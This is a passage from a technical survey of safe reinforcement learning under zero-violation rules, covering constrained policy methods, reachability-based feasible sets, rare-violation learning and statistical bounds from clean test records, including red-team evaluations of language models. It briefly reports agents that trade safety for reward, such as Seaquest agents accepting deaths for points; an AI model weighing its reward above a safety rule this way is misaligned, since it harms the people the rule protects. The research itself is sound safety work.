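| Point Goal | 1.6 (68%) | −1.3 (86%) | 0.09 (79%) |
| Car Goal | 1.4 (66%) | −0.73 (82%) | 0.23 (75%) |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 (100%) | 880 (100%) | 72 (60%) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 (98%) | −3.8 (99%) | 1.3 (33%) |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO and CPO were equally safe, but SB-TRPO got about eight times as much reward. Most of CPO's updates there were at right angles to the direction of higher reward or pointed away from it, which suggests that many of them were recovery steps. Most of SB-TRPO's updates were 60 to 70 degrees from that direction. This is good evidence that CPO gets stuck in practice in much the same way as in the example.

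The results are less encouraging on the four pushing and goal tasks, where SB-TRPO violated the rule in 21% to 34% of episodes. CPO was safer on three of them, by 16 to 22 percentage points. Wagner and coauthors prefer SB-TRPO because it combines a positive reward with a safety rate above 50%. This is a sensible measure of progress, but a designer with a zero-tolerance requirement would rank CPO higher on those three tasks and deploy neither algorithm. None of the eleven algorithms had a safety rate above 93% on any of the four tasks.

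Violations can occur even when the reported safety rate is 100%. SB-TRPO's average cost on Hopper Velocity was 0.00028, and since costs can't be negative, at least one violation must have occurred.

These results also don't match the theorem, which implies that every β below 1 leads to the same final cost and reward. When Wagner and coauthors varied β from 0.6 to 0.9, higher values gave safer policies with less reward, and the tradeoff was nearly linear. The trained policies were evidently still far from the limit the theorem describes. The researchers attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all the algorithms, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

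### Paying for the excess cost

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents FCPO, an algorithm that lets the predicted cost exceed the limit but subtracts a penalty of σ per unit of excess. Every update then has a solution, even when the limit can't be met, so the algorithm needs no separate recovery step.

As with other exact penalties, σ must be at least the largest optimal multiplier, which may not be finite when the limit is zero. The experiments all use a cost limit of 25, so they don't test this case. FCPO's average cost was below 25 on six of eight tasks, and on a swimming task it scored 147 points, compared with 39 for CPO. Changing σ from 5 to 40 made little difference. FCPO is therefore a strong method for positive limits, but these results are little evidence of how well it handles prohibitions. None of the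 five algorithms in the comparison had an average cost of zero on any task.

### Randomness that training never removes

Some violations come from the form of the policy itself. When there are finitely many actions, gradient methods usually train a softmax policy. The network gives each action a a score z(a), and the policy chooses that action with probability

e^z(a) / (sum of e^z over all actions)

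An action's probability is positive for any finite score, so the policy never rules out an action completely. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability for the same reason. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the policy is usually a normal distribution around a learned average, which also covers every possible action. Wagner and coauthors used policies of this kind.

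Small probabilities add up over long runs. If the chance of a forbidden action is one in a million at each step, the chance of at least one in a million steps is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

If an agent can reach a state where some action causes a violation, no softmax policy has an expected cost of exactly zero. The algorithm is therefore searching a set of policies that contains no policy that meets the limit. In a Lagrangian method, the multiplier also never stops rising, because the true expected cost never reaches zero.

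The probability gets harder to reduce as it shrinks. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the gradient for an action's score is proportional to the action's probability, so a rare action's score hardly changes. Its probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so reaching one in a million takes about a thousand times as many updates as reaching one in a thousand. Natural policy gradients, which Ding and coauthors use, correct for this. With exact values, they can shrink the probability by a roughly constant factor at each update, but it never reaches zero.

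As with soft actor-critic, the designer can switch off the randomness after training. The agent then always takes the most probable action, or the average one if actions are continuous. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi et al., 2024) describes this as common practice. Switching off the randomness suits prohibitions better than violation limits above zero, which may require a randomized policy. If the trained courier takes the safe route with probability 0.999, its deterministic version always takes it, and the violation probability drops to exactly zero.

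Sun and coauthors also switched off the randomness in their tests. On a humanoid robot task, the average cost fell from about 24 in training to 6 in testing. On Point Goal it stayed at about 30, so randomness was not the main cause of violations there.

Removing a policy's randomness can also make it less safe. If the most probable action in some state is forbidden, the deterministic policy takes that action every time it reaches the state. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyzes the effect of removing the randomness, assuming that reward and cost vary smoothly with the policy. That assumption can fail for collisions, because without randomness a tiny change in steering may turn a near miss into a hit.

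The deterministic policy may also reach states that were rarely visited in training. If an agent takes its most probable action 60% of the time at each of 20 steps, only about one training episode in 27,000 consists entirely of such actions, but the deterministic policy chooses them every time. A low violation rate in training is therefore weak evidence about the policy that the designer deploys, which needs to be tested separately.

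## Situations in which no action is free of violation

A car is traveling at 20 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the wall is 30 m away and there is no room to swerve, the car hits it under every policy. Full braking only lowers the speed at impact to 10 m/s.

A rule is infeasible when no policy can satisfy it. This can happen in three ways:

- The violation is already unavoidable, as it is for this car.
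- Chance gives every action some risk. If the brakes fail once in a million uses, even a careful driver sometimes hits the wall, so no policy that involves driving satisfies the rule with probability one.
- Two absolute rules conflict. If the next lane is empty, the car can avoid the wall by swerving, but a second rule may say that it must never leave its lane. It can obey either rule but not both.

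*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict of this kind. On a slippery road, a sharp swerve may avoid the obstacle but make the car skid, while a gentler one keeps the car stable but may hit the obstacle. A designer can rank the rules in advance to settle which takes priority, but changing the rules does not shorten the car's braking distance.

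### Computing which states are still safe

The feasible set is the set of states from which some policy avoids violation forever. For the car, it contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/10. At 20 m/s that distance is 40 m, so a car 30 m from the wall is already outside the set.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds this set by asking how bad things will get at their worst. It uses a safety measure h(s) that is positive during a violation and zero or negative otherwise. For the car, let h be minus the distance to the wall, and treat the wall as a line that the car can cross, so that h = 10 means 10 m too far. The value of a state is then

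V(s) = min over policies of [ max over time of h(sₜ) ]

and the state is feasible exactly when V(s) ≤ 0. For deterministic systems, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, give the matching recursion for actions:

Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

This equation keeps the worse of the present and the best available future, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation adds the present reward to the future value. V(s) is the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions. The table applies the equation to a car braking fully from 20 m/s, in one-second steps. We fill in the V columns from the bottom up.

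| Seconds of braking | Speed (m/s) | h, from 30 m | V, from 30 m | h, from 50 m | V, from 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −30 | 10 | −50 | −10 |
| 1 | 15 | −12.5 | 10 | −32.5 | −10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | −12.5 | −10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The recursion also shows which actions are safe. If the car coasts for a second from 50 m, it ends up at 30 m, where V = 10, so Q is 10 and coasting is forbidden. From 60 m, coasting for a second leaves exactly 40 m, where V = 0, so the car may coast for that second but must then brake.

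Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same set by elimination. They start with every state that is not itself a violation. In each round, they remove the states from which no action leads, with probability one, to a state still in the set. At 20 m/s, the distance the car needs rises over successive rounds from 0 to 17.5, 30, 37.5 and then 40 m, where it stays. They prove that the shrinking sets converge to the feasible set under mild continuity conditions, including in random environments.

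In a random environment, however, the set of safe states may be empty. Jiang and coauthors avoid this by assuming that disturbances stay within a fixed range, and they count a state as safe only if some way of driving avoids a violation under every disturbance in that range. If a wet road can reduce the car's braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop instead of 40. The guarantee doesn't cover a complete brake failure, which is outside the range.

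### Learning without knowing the feasible set

A learning agent usually doesn't know the feasible set in advance. Suppose a tenth of the car's training episodes start 30 m from the wall. Every policy then averages at least 0.1 violations per episode, so a Lagrangian method with a limit of zero keeps raising its multiplier. The same multiplier applies to all states, so the penalty also grows in states where the car could drive safely, and it eventually outweighs the reward.

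*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of excessive caution in a standard policy-gradient method with a learned multiplier and a cost limit of zero. The method had few violations but earned almost no reward.

An agent can also mistake its own lack of skill for infeasibility. A beginner that brakes too late also crashes from 50 m, and may conclude that a crash from that distance is unavoidable. RESPO, a method by Ganai and coauthors, learns the probability of a violation under the safest policy. When this estimate changed too fast, it tracked the probability under the current policy instead. When it changed too slowly, the multiplier could grow very large before the estimate became accurate. Both settings produced overcautious policies with low rewards.

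In a deterministic environment, one safe run from a state proves that the state is feasible, but even many crashes don't prove it infeasible. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses safe runs in this way to estimate the feasible set during training. Its policies stayed safe across significantly more starting conditions than those of earlier methods. A single safe run isn't proof of feasibility in a random environment, because it may be luck.

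### Errors at the boundary

Most learning methods add a discount factor to the recursion so that the estimates converge:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{ h(s), V(s′) }

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, note that the solution approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. When γ is below 1, the solution gives some weight to the present, when the car is still far from the wall. With γ = 0.9 and steps of one second, the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 40 m to about 33 m, so a car at 35 m counts as safe although it is certain to crash. With γ = 0.99, the boundary is at about 39.3 m.

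Neural networks add errors of their own. Wang and Zhang measured these errors on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can avoid a circular obstacle only by steering. They compared three learned sets with an accurate numerical solution at 60,000 test states. MoViL, which is their own method, and FISOR both learned from 200,000 recorded steps, while FVI was given the car's dynamics.

| Method | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe | Training time |
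|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL makes the fewest errors overall, but FISOR is the best of the three for a prohibition because it accepts almost no unsafe states, although it rejects some usable ones. Discounting alone would shift the errors toward accepting unsafe states. FISOR may be cautious because it approximates the minimum over actions with a smoothed value that lies above the true minimum.

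Even a small error rate matters, because the reward often draws the agent to the boundary. Zhang and coauthors tested a simulated point mass that had to stay between −1 and 1 but earned the most reward at −2 and 2. The trained agent moved along the edge of the feasible set and braked at the last moment.

Li and coauthors prove that if the error in Q never exceeds ε, the only unsafe states and actions wrongly accepted are those with a true value between 0 and ε. With an error of at most 2 m, the car can misjudge only distances between 38 and 40 m as safe. Requiring an estimate of −2 or less, instead of 0 or less, prevents these mistakes, but the car may then brake up to 4 m earlier than necessary. They used no such margin in their experiments, and they acknowledge that it is hard to know when a bound on the error holds.

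### What to do when a violation is unavoidable

Telling the agent to minimize the probability of a violation does not help the car at 30 m, because that probability is 1 under every policy. All actions tie on safety, so an agent that ranks safety strictly above reward chooses by reward, and it accelerates into the wall if it is rewarded for speed.

Many reachability methods minimize the severity of the worst violation instead. Inside the feasible set they maximize reward subject to the rule, and outside it they minimize the highest future value of h, so the car brakes. FAITH does both with a single learned network, which corrects the action that the reward-seeking policy proposes. Training minimizes

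‖a − a₀‖² + λ · max{ 0, Q(s, a) + δ }

where a₀ is the proposed action, a the corrected one, λ a penalty weight and δ a safety margin. If safe actions exist, a large λ favors the one closest to the proposal. If none exists, the second term is positive for every action, and the network moves towards the action with the lowest predicted harm. With exact minimization, the harm exceeds the lowest possible by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two actions.

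In the point-mass test, 350 of the sampled starting states were infeasible. From these, the agent overshot the limit by 0.15 on average, the same as an optimal controller. But with λ at a quarter of its usual maximum, the average overshoot rose to 0.33, and the agent violated the rule in almost every run where it could have stayed safe.

Zhang and coauthors also trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to stay out of an area reserved for people. In ordinary walking, it succeeded in 99.95% of 4,096 episodes, with about two violations, and earned 97% as much reward as a robot without safety training. When they pushed the robot at the start, it succeeded in 85% of episodes. If it could not recover its balance, it often fell away from the reserved area. In the episodes where every method failed, it intruded by 0.15 m on average, compared with 0.25 m for the robot without safety training.

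Methods that minimize the largest violation ignore how long a violation lasts. Suppose a car has drifted out of its lane. It can either return after two seconds, reaching at most 1 m over the line, or stay 0.9 m over the line forever. The second option has the lower peak, so these methods choose it. Ganai and coauthors raise this objection against RCRL (2022), an earlier reachability method. Their method, RESPO, instead minimizes the discounted sum of violations, which favors returning to the lane. They prove that in a deterministic environment, with a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy under this objective returns to the feasible set whenever that is possible.

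RESPO was also an early attempt to handle randomness. Ganai and coauthors argue that requiring a violation probability of exactly zero is impractical in random environments, because large parts of the state space would count as infeasible. RESPO therefore weights reward by 1 − φ and the sum of violations by φ, where φ is the violation probability under the safest policy. It also requires zero cost with probability 1 − φ and uses a multiplier to enforce this. Where some risk is unavoidable, the multiplier can again keep rising until it reaches a preset cap.

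In the 2023 experiments, RESPO had no violations on one running task and the highest reward among the safety methods. On a task with buttons and moving obstacles, RCRL had slightly higher reward than RESPO but over three times as many violations.

Li and coauthors reran RESPO in 2026 on two tasks with a speed limit. After 10 million training steps, RESPO broke the limit in about 8 of every 1,000 steps on both tasks. Their own method averaged 0.0 and 0.5 violations per 1,000 steps after 1 million training steps. It trains a diffusion policy, which builds an action by gradually removing noise and can keep several separate options open. This helps when a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, because a policy that averages the two routes would steer into the obstacle. Outside the feasible set, the method steers towards less severe violations but does not guarantee recovery.

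Other 2026 methods learn from recorded data. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained on each recorded step either to raise reward or to reduce violations, depending on whether the state seems feasible. Once trained, the agent generates 16 candidate actions, discards those that seem unsafe and takes the most rewarding of the rest. If none passes, it takes the least hazardous one. MoViL uses a similar fallback. On a shared set of driving tasks, Keswani and colleagues' method averaged a cost of 3.5 per episode and MoViL 0.3. Both count as safe under the benchmark's positive limits, but neither meets a limit of zero.

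### Relaxing the rule

Engineers often make an impossible constraint solvable by adding a slack variable, the amount by which the system may exceed the limit, and penalizing it. For the car at 30 m, the rule "do not pass the wall" becomes "pass the wall by at most x meters", with a penalty for each meter. The smallest possible x is 10. As with any penalty, setting it too low permits avoidable violations, so the car may run into the wall even from 50 m.

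When two rules conflict, the designer can keep the more important one absolute and relax the other. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025) let the system break the less important rule for at most a fixed total time. They include the remaining time in the state, as with a damage budget, and compute the states from which the system can reach its target even under the worst disturbances. They tested the method on an aircraft making an emergency descent after losing its engine. They prove that a time budget of zero is equivalent to making both rules absolute, in which case there may be no safe states.

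The designer has to explicitly rank the violations. Jiang and coauthors combine collision and skidding into one safety measure, roughly the larger of the two after dividing each by a scaling factor. These factors may look like a technical detail, and they don't change which states satisfy both rules. But when the car can't satisfy both, they determine how many meters of collision count as much as a given amount of skidding.

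Ganai and coauthors gave two simulated drones that had to pass through a narrow tunnel three rules, in order of priority: avoiding the walls, keeping at least 0.5 m apart, and staying within 0.8 m of each other for communication. The drones never touched the walls and almost always kept their distance. They broke the communication rule in the middle of the flight because only one could pass through the tunnel at a time.

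### When tiny differences in risk decide everything

Under strict priority, reward decides only between exact ties, and these are rare once every option carries some risk. Add a third route to the two that the roadworks leave the courier:

| Route | Risk of a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.01 | 10 |
| Safe | 0.001 | 8 |
| All-day detour | 0.000999 | 1 |

Strict priority chooses the detour. Moving from the fast route to the safe one gives up about 222 points per violation prevented, which is the penalty threshold for those two routes. Moving from the safe route to the detour gives up 7 points to reduce the risk by one in a million, or 7 million points per violation prevented. If staying at the depot is slightly less risky than the detour, the courier never leaves. Detecting the difference in risk between the safe route and the detour by experiment would also take billions of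 trips.

The humanoid robot shows a milder version of this. After a push, FAITH kept the robot out of the protected area in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 84.5% for the safest version of a simpler filter. With 4,096 episodes, that difference could well be due to chance. FAITH also earned about 30% less reward, which Zhang and coauthors explain by saying that their method does not trade safety for reward.

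Always choosing the action that looks safest may not be the safest policy. When Wang and Zhang made their agent take the action with the lowest predicted cost at every step, it earned much less reward and had a higher cost than their full method, which did this only when the proposed action failed the safety test. The cost predictions are based on the agent afterwards behaving as in the recorded data, so small differences between them are unreliable.

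A designer can treat all risks below a threshold as equal, but this permits those risks and can keep value-based learning from converging, as Lee and colleagues showed. The designer can also leave remote risks out of the model. If the model assumes that the brakes always work, careful driving and standing still both have a modeled risk of zero, so the agent can choose between them based on reward. The agent then obeys the rule perfectly in the model, but its real brakes can still fail.

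## Learning from violations that stop occurring

With most of the methods so far, an agent learns about violations by committing them. The courier incurs a cost when it hits someone, but not when it narrowly misses. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out a contradiction in combining such a signal with a limit of zero. Once the violations stop, the agent receives no more penalties and loses what it learned about the danger, so it has to keep committing violations to retain it. They conclude that such an agent can't learn a policy with zero violations, even after training has converged.

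Many learners, though not all, go through a cycle in which violations become rare, their estimates of danger drift, and the violations return.

### How an agent loses track of a danger

Suppose the courier learns with a table of values, the fast route has p = 0.001, and a violation carries a penalty of 10,000. Each update moves an entry a tenth of the way towards the latest result. The entry for the fast route stays at 10 until the first violation, which lowers it to −990. The courier then takes the safe route, worth 8. It still explores the fast route now and then, and every trip there without a violation moves the entry back towards 10. After 59 such trips the entry is above 8 again, and the courier returns to the fast route until it hits someone else. The chance that 59 fast trips contain no violation is 94%.

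Two changes would break this cycle. If the updates shrink over time at a suitable rate, the entry settles at its true average of 0. If the courier stops exploring, the entry stays at −990 because nothing updates it.

Neural networks lack this second protection, because an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this effect in deep Q-networks, which learn from a stored sample of past steps (*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, 2016). As the agent improves, violations become rare or absent in the sample, and the network stops assigning low values to the states that led to them.

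The simplest test is a game in which a player on a hill moves left or right and earns more the higher it stands. The top is at the right-hand edge, and a player that steps over either edge falls off. A good policy only has to turn back near the top. The network quickly learned to do this, but with further training it ended up always moving right. On a pole-balancing task, it ended up failing at a constant rate. Both problems have simple solutions, so the failures can't be explained by difficulty.

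In a gradient method with a limit of zero, the learned multiplier can't fall. But it multiplies a measured cost, which is zero for every action in a batch without violations, so the penalty gives no signal about which actions to avoid. Many methods also train a network to predict costs. This preserves the signal for a while, but the predictions then drift towards zero because all the new examples are zero. A designer can stop the drift by ending training, but must do so when the policy happens to be free of violations.

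### How rarely a batch contains a violation

The signal gets weaker as the courier improves. In the simplest gradient estimate, only trips with a violation contribute to the cost part, so the estimate is proportional to the number of violations in the batch. If a batch contains m violations on average, the typical relative error is about 1/√m, and an error of 10% takes about 100 violations. For p = 0.001 this gives:

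| Share of trips on the fast route | Batches of 100 trips with a violation | Trips needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9% | 200,000 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1 million |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 million |

A larger penalty doesn't reduce this error, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes this problem for a car with a small accident probability p. If ordinary rewards are between −1 and 1, the penalty r must be far larger than 1/p. The variance of the total reward grows with pr², so it is also far larger than 1/p. For the courier with a penalty of 10,000, the reward for a fast trip has a standard deviation of 316 points, so estimating the average reward to within a point takes about 100,000 fast trips.

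Liu and Feng (2022) describe this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They compare a gradient estimate from all the data with one that sets the contribution of uneventful driving to zero, which is its true average. If uneventful samples are as noisy as critical ones and a fraction ρ of samples is critical, the first estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the second, or at least a million times when ρ = 0.000001. Discarding uneventful samples is not enough, though. The courier's cost estimate already ignores uneventful trips and is still very noisy.

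More usefully, they point out that crashes alone make a poor set of critical events. The learner also needs near misses, in which the car avoided a crash, to find out which actions help.

Some experimental evidence suggests that rarity hurts gradient methods in particular. *Policy search with rare significant events* tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular gradient method that keeps each update small, on a task of choosing partners to cooperate with. When only a tenth of the events mattered, two versions of PPO scored 35.7 and 24.9 on average, compared with 46.2 for an evolution strategy, which tries many varied policies and keeps the better ones. However, the courier's violations are far rarer than one in ten, and an evolution strategy can't learn from a violation that never happens either.

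### Changing the limit or changing the cost

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) investigated why constrained methods fail to meet a cost limit of zero. It tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a learned multiplier to PPO, in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. In the main task, a simulated robot had to reach goals without entering circular hazards, and the cost was positive only inside a hazard. Both algorithms brought the average cost per episode down to about 0.5 when the limit was 0.5, but when the limit was 0, both still had violations after training had converged.

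He and colleagues first tried limits below zero, hoping that the algorithms would miss these too but end up at zero. Next they kept the limit at zero and charged the robot for approaching danger:

cₜ = max(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, 0)

where dₜ is the distance to the nearest hazard at step t. Finally, they searched for a cost function automatically and added it to the original cost. The violations that remained after training were:

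| Cost and limit | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost, limit 0 | Some | Some |
| Original cost, limit −0.1 | Almost none | Some |
| Original cost, limit −1.0 | None | Some |
| Cost for approaching a hazard, limit 0 | None | Almost none |
| Original plus searched cost, limit 0 | None | None |

Negative limits helped only CPO, and its reward fell significantly. No policy can meet a negative limit, so CPO takes only recovery steps. As He and colleagues explain, PPO-Lagrangian applies much the same penalty as before. Raising the penalty for violations also has no effect in a batch that contains none.

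With a cost for approaching hazards, CPO quickly reached zero violations, but its reward fell. PPO-Lagrangian took longer and came close to zero with a satisfactory reward. Small changes to the cost formula made a large difference. When moving away from a hazard earned a negative cost, both algorithms failed to reach zero because retreats could cancel out violations. When every step towards a hazard incurred a flat cost of 1, violations nearly disappeared, but the algorithms also lost most of their reward.

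### Searching for a cost function

The search in *AutoCost* works like breeding. Each candidate is a tiny neural network with 41 adjustable numbers, which turns the robot's readings of nearby obstacles into a non-negative cost. The procedure is:

1. Create 50 random candidates.
2. Train both algorithms with each candidate's cost added to the original.
3. Keep the 10% of candidates that lead to the fewest violations. If more than 10% lead to none, keep those with the highest reward.
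4. Make new candidates by randomly changing the survivors, and repeat from step 2.

No candidate in the first generation led to zero violations, but more and more did in later generations. The search took 54 hours on one machine.

He and his colleagues then tested the best candidate on tasks, obstacles and robots that the search had not used. Both algorithms converged to zero measured violations in every test except the one with a four-legged robot, where only PPO-Lagrangian did. CPO never learned to do anything useful with that robot, with or without the extra cost. Rewards were generally lower with the extra cost than without it.

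The searched cost was positive in a zone around each hazard, so it acts as a safety margin. A margin tuned by hand also reached zero violations, but with much less reward, and the designer had to know the size of the hazards and the robot's distance from them. The searched cost reduced violations but did not eliminate them when used without the original cost.

Even after the robots stopped entering hazards, they kept entering the margin, so the sum of the two costs stayed above the limit of zero and continued to provide a training signal. This suggests how the method avoids the contradiction that Ma and colleagues describe.

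"Zero" here refers to the average cost of trained policies in simulation, over five training runs per setting. *AutoCost* does not prove that the next episode will be free of violations. The search also requires many violations, since every generation trains 100 agents from scratch and scores them by how often they enter hazards. Those violations are acceptable in a simulator, but hardly acceptable when training a courier among people.

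### Flagging danger before it happens

A designer who understands the danger can write the warning signal directly. Ma and colleagues use a safety index, a formula that rises as a collision becomes more likely:

φ = σ + dₘᵢₙⁿ − dⁿ − k · ḋ

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, dₘᵢₙ is the smallest permitted distance, and ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the agent is approaching. The designer chooses the positive numbers σ, n and k. Suppose the courier must stay at least 1 m from people, with σ = 0.1, n = 1 and k = 1. If the courier stands still 3 m from someone, φ is −1.9. If it is moving towards that person at 3 m/s from the same distance, φ is 1.1, which indicates danger while the courier is still 2 m outside the forbidden zone.

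The agent must keep the index φ below zero or, when φ is higher, reduce it by at least a set amount at each step. The safe set actor-critic (SSAC) algorithm trains one network to predict how far each action would break this rule and another to set a separate multiplier for each state. SSAC can compute φ after any step, including a safe one, so it still has a training signal when violations stop.

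If a policy starts in a safe state and obeys the rule in every state, it never violates the safety requirement. This result assumes that the environment is deterministic and every state has an action that obeys the rule. The agent must also observe distances and speeds. The convergence proof covers only a locally best policy under idealized learning, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular trained network is safe.

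In four Safety Gym tasks, SSAC had a few violations early in training before its recorded violation rate fell to zero, while CPO and two Lagrangian methods with a limit of zero continued to have violations throughout training. SSAC earned less reward, partly because some of the other agents drove straight through hazards. The recorded rate is an average over the latest 20 episodes in each of five training runs, so a very low violation rate could also appear as zero.

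In a simulated road intersection, a cost rate of about 0.5% remained, which Ma and colleagues attribute to a flaw in the traffic simulator that sometimes made other vehicles run into the agent's car after it had stopped. They still describe the policy as having zero violations, which is fair only if the rule prohibits causing collisions rather than being involved in any.

### Reusing past violations

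An agent can also store its past violations. Lipton and colleagues' method puts the last few steps before each catastrophe in a permanent "danger" store and earlier steps in a "safe" one. A separate network trains on equal numbers of examples from both stores and learns to predict whether a catastrophe is near. The main network receives a penalty in proportion to that prediction. Because half of the examples always come from the danger store, the steps that led to catastrophes remain common in training however rare catastrophes become.

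On the hill, every agent with this addition stopped falling off within 14 episodes. Replaying catastrophes more often to the main network did not help, so the extra benefit seems to come from marking the steps that lead up to them. In pole-balancing, some agents kept failing when the store held only the last five steps, because by then it was too late to recover, so the researchers used 20.

In the Atari game *Asteroids*, agents lost fewer lives, but in *Seaquest* they scored higher and died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the *Seaquest* agents traded lives for points, which a finite penalty allows. Their theorems limit how much reward the method can lose, but not how many catastrophes occur.

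The method needs only a way to recognize a catastrophe after the fact, but some catastrophes have to happen before it can learn. Learning also requires unsafe runs when people can only label whole runs as safe or unsafe. *TraCeS* (2025) learns a cost for each step from such labels, so it gets more information from each unsafe run, but it still needs unsafe runs.

### Violations generated by a model

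*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* replaces real violations with imagined ones. Its method, PROCO, learns from recorded data from which the experimenters have removed every violation:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the rule, and writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to label near-violations as unsafe too.
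2. The program has to flag all of 100 real violations set aside for this check, and between 10% and 30% of the safe records. If it doesn't, the language model receives the results and tries again, up to ten times.
3. Several neural networks learn from the safe records to predict the next state.
4. The agent simulates slightly random actions from recorded states, and keeps the results that the program labels unsafe.
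5. A reachability recursion like the one in the previous section uses these results to identify recorded states from which a violation is unavoidable.

For a robot that had to stay 0.3 m away from hazards, the first program flagged only 2% of the safe records. The second program used a distance of 0.6 m and flagged 40%. The language model then settled on 0.45 m.

The experimenters added PROCO to three existing methods and tested them on 17 tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with 20 test episodes for each of three training runs:

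| Method | Average cost, without → with PROCO | Tasks counted as safe | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

This is a large improvement, although FISOR and CAPS lost most of their reward. The paper reports FISOR's improvement as more than 1,000%, which in ordinary terms is a 94% reduction in cost.

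The results are still far from zero violations. The table lists costs divided by ten, and a task counts as safe if its listed cost is at most 1, so a robot can average ten violating steps per episode and still pass. FISOR with PROCO averaged about six violating steps, and its listed cost was 0.00 on only two of the 17 tasks.

The paper proves that, under two main conditions, PROCO flags every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The violation must follow within a fixed number of steps, and the true next state must always be among those that the networks predict. The paper acknowledges that the second condition rarely holds in practice, so PROCO simulates only one step ahead and relies on the cautious labels to detect danger early.

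Although there are only 100 real violations, they also matter because they show when the language model's program misses some. For a walking robot with a speed limit, the language model correctly translated the rule and added a 5% margin, but its program missed two of the 100. The robot's observations give its speed only at the end of each step, so it can break the limit mid-step without this being recorded. In response, the language model raised the margin to 10% and then to 15%. Across all 17 tasks, FISOR with PROCO had an average cost of 1.45 when the language model could not revise its program, compared with 0.60 when it could revise it up to ten times. A designer with no recorded violations could still check how many safe records the program flags, but could not detect the violations it misses.

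## What a finite number of trials can establish

A finite number of trials, whether used to train a policy or to check one, can show that violations are rare, but ruling them out altogether requires knowledge that doesn't come from the trials.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the courier completes N trips without a violation. If each trip independently carries a probability p of a violation, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ᴺ. By a common convention, a value of p is too high to be plausible if it would produce the record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

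p ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A thousand clean trips thus show, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 0.3%. To show that p is below one in a million takes three million clean trips, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. No number of trips brings the bound down to zero, whereas a single violation proves at once that the policy breaks the rule.

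The same paper applies the rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a language model produce harmful output. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%. The largest of the eight test sets the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the bound to 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none in the 520-prompt test. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

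The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. The designer can't infer from three million trips in dry weather how the courier behaves on ice, and any further training produces a new policy, so the count starts again. The bound also doesn't cover people who are trying to make the agent break the rule, because they don't choose situations at random.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0%, without the number of trials or a rounding convention, doesn't establish that there were no violations. Four violations in 10,000 trials, for example, round to 0.0%. Developers also count different things. One OpenAI result in the paper covers repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks and allows 30 attempts at each, so neither number can simply replace N in the formula.

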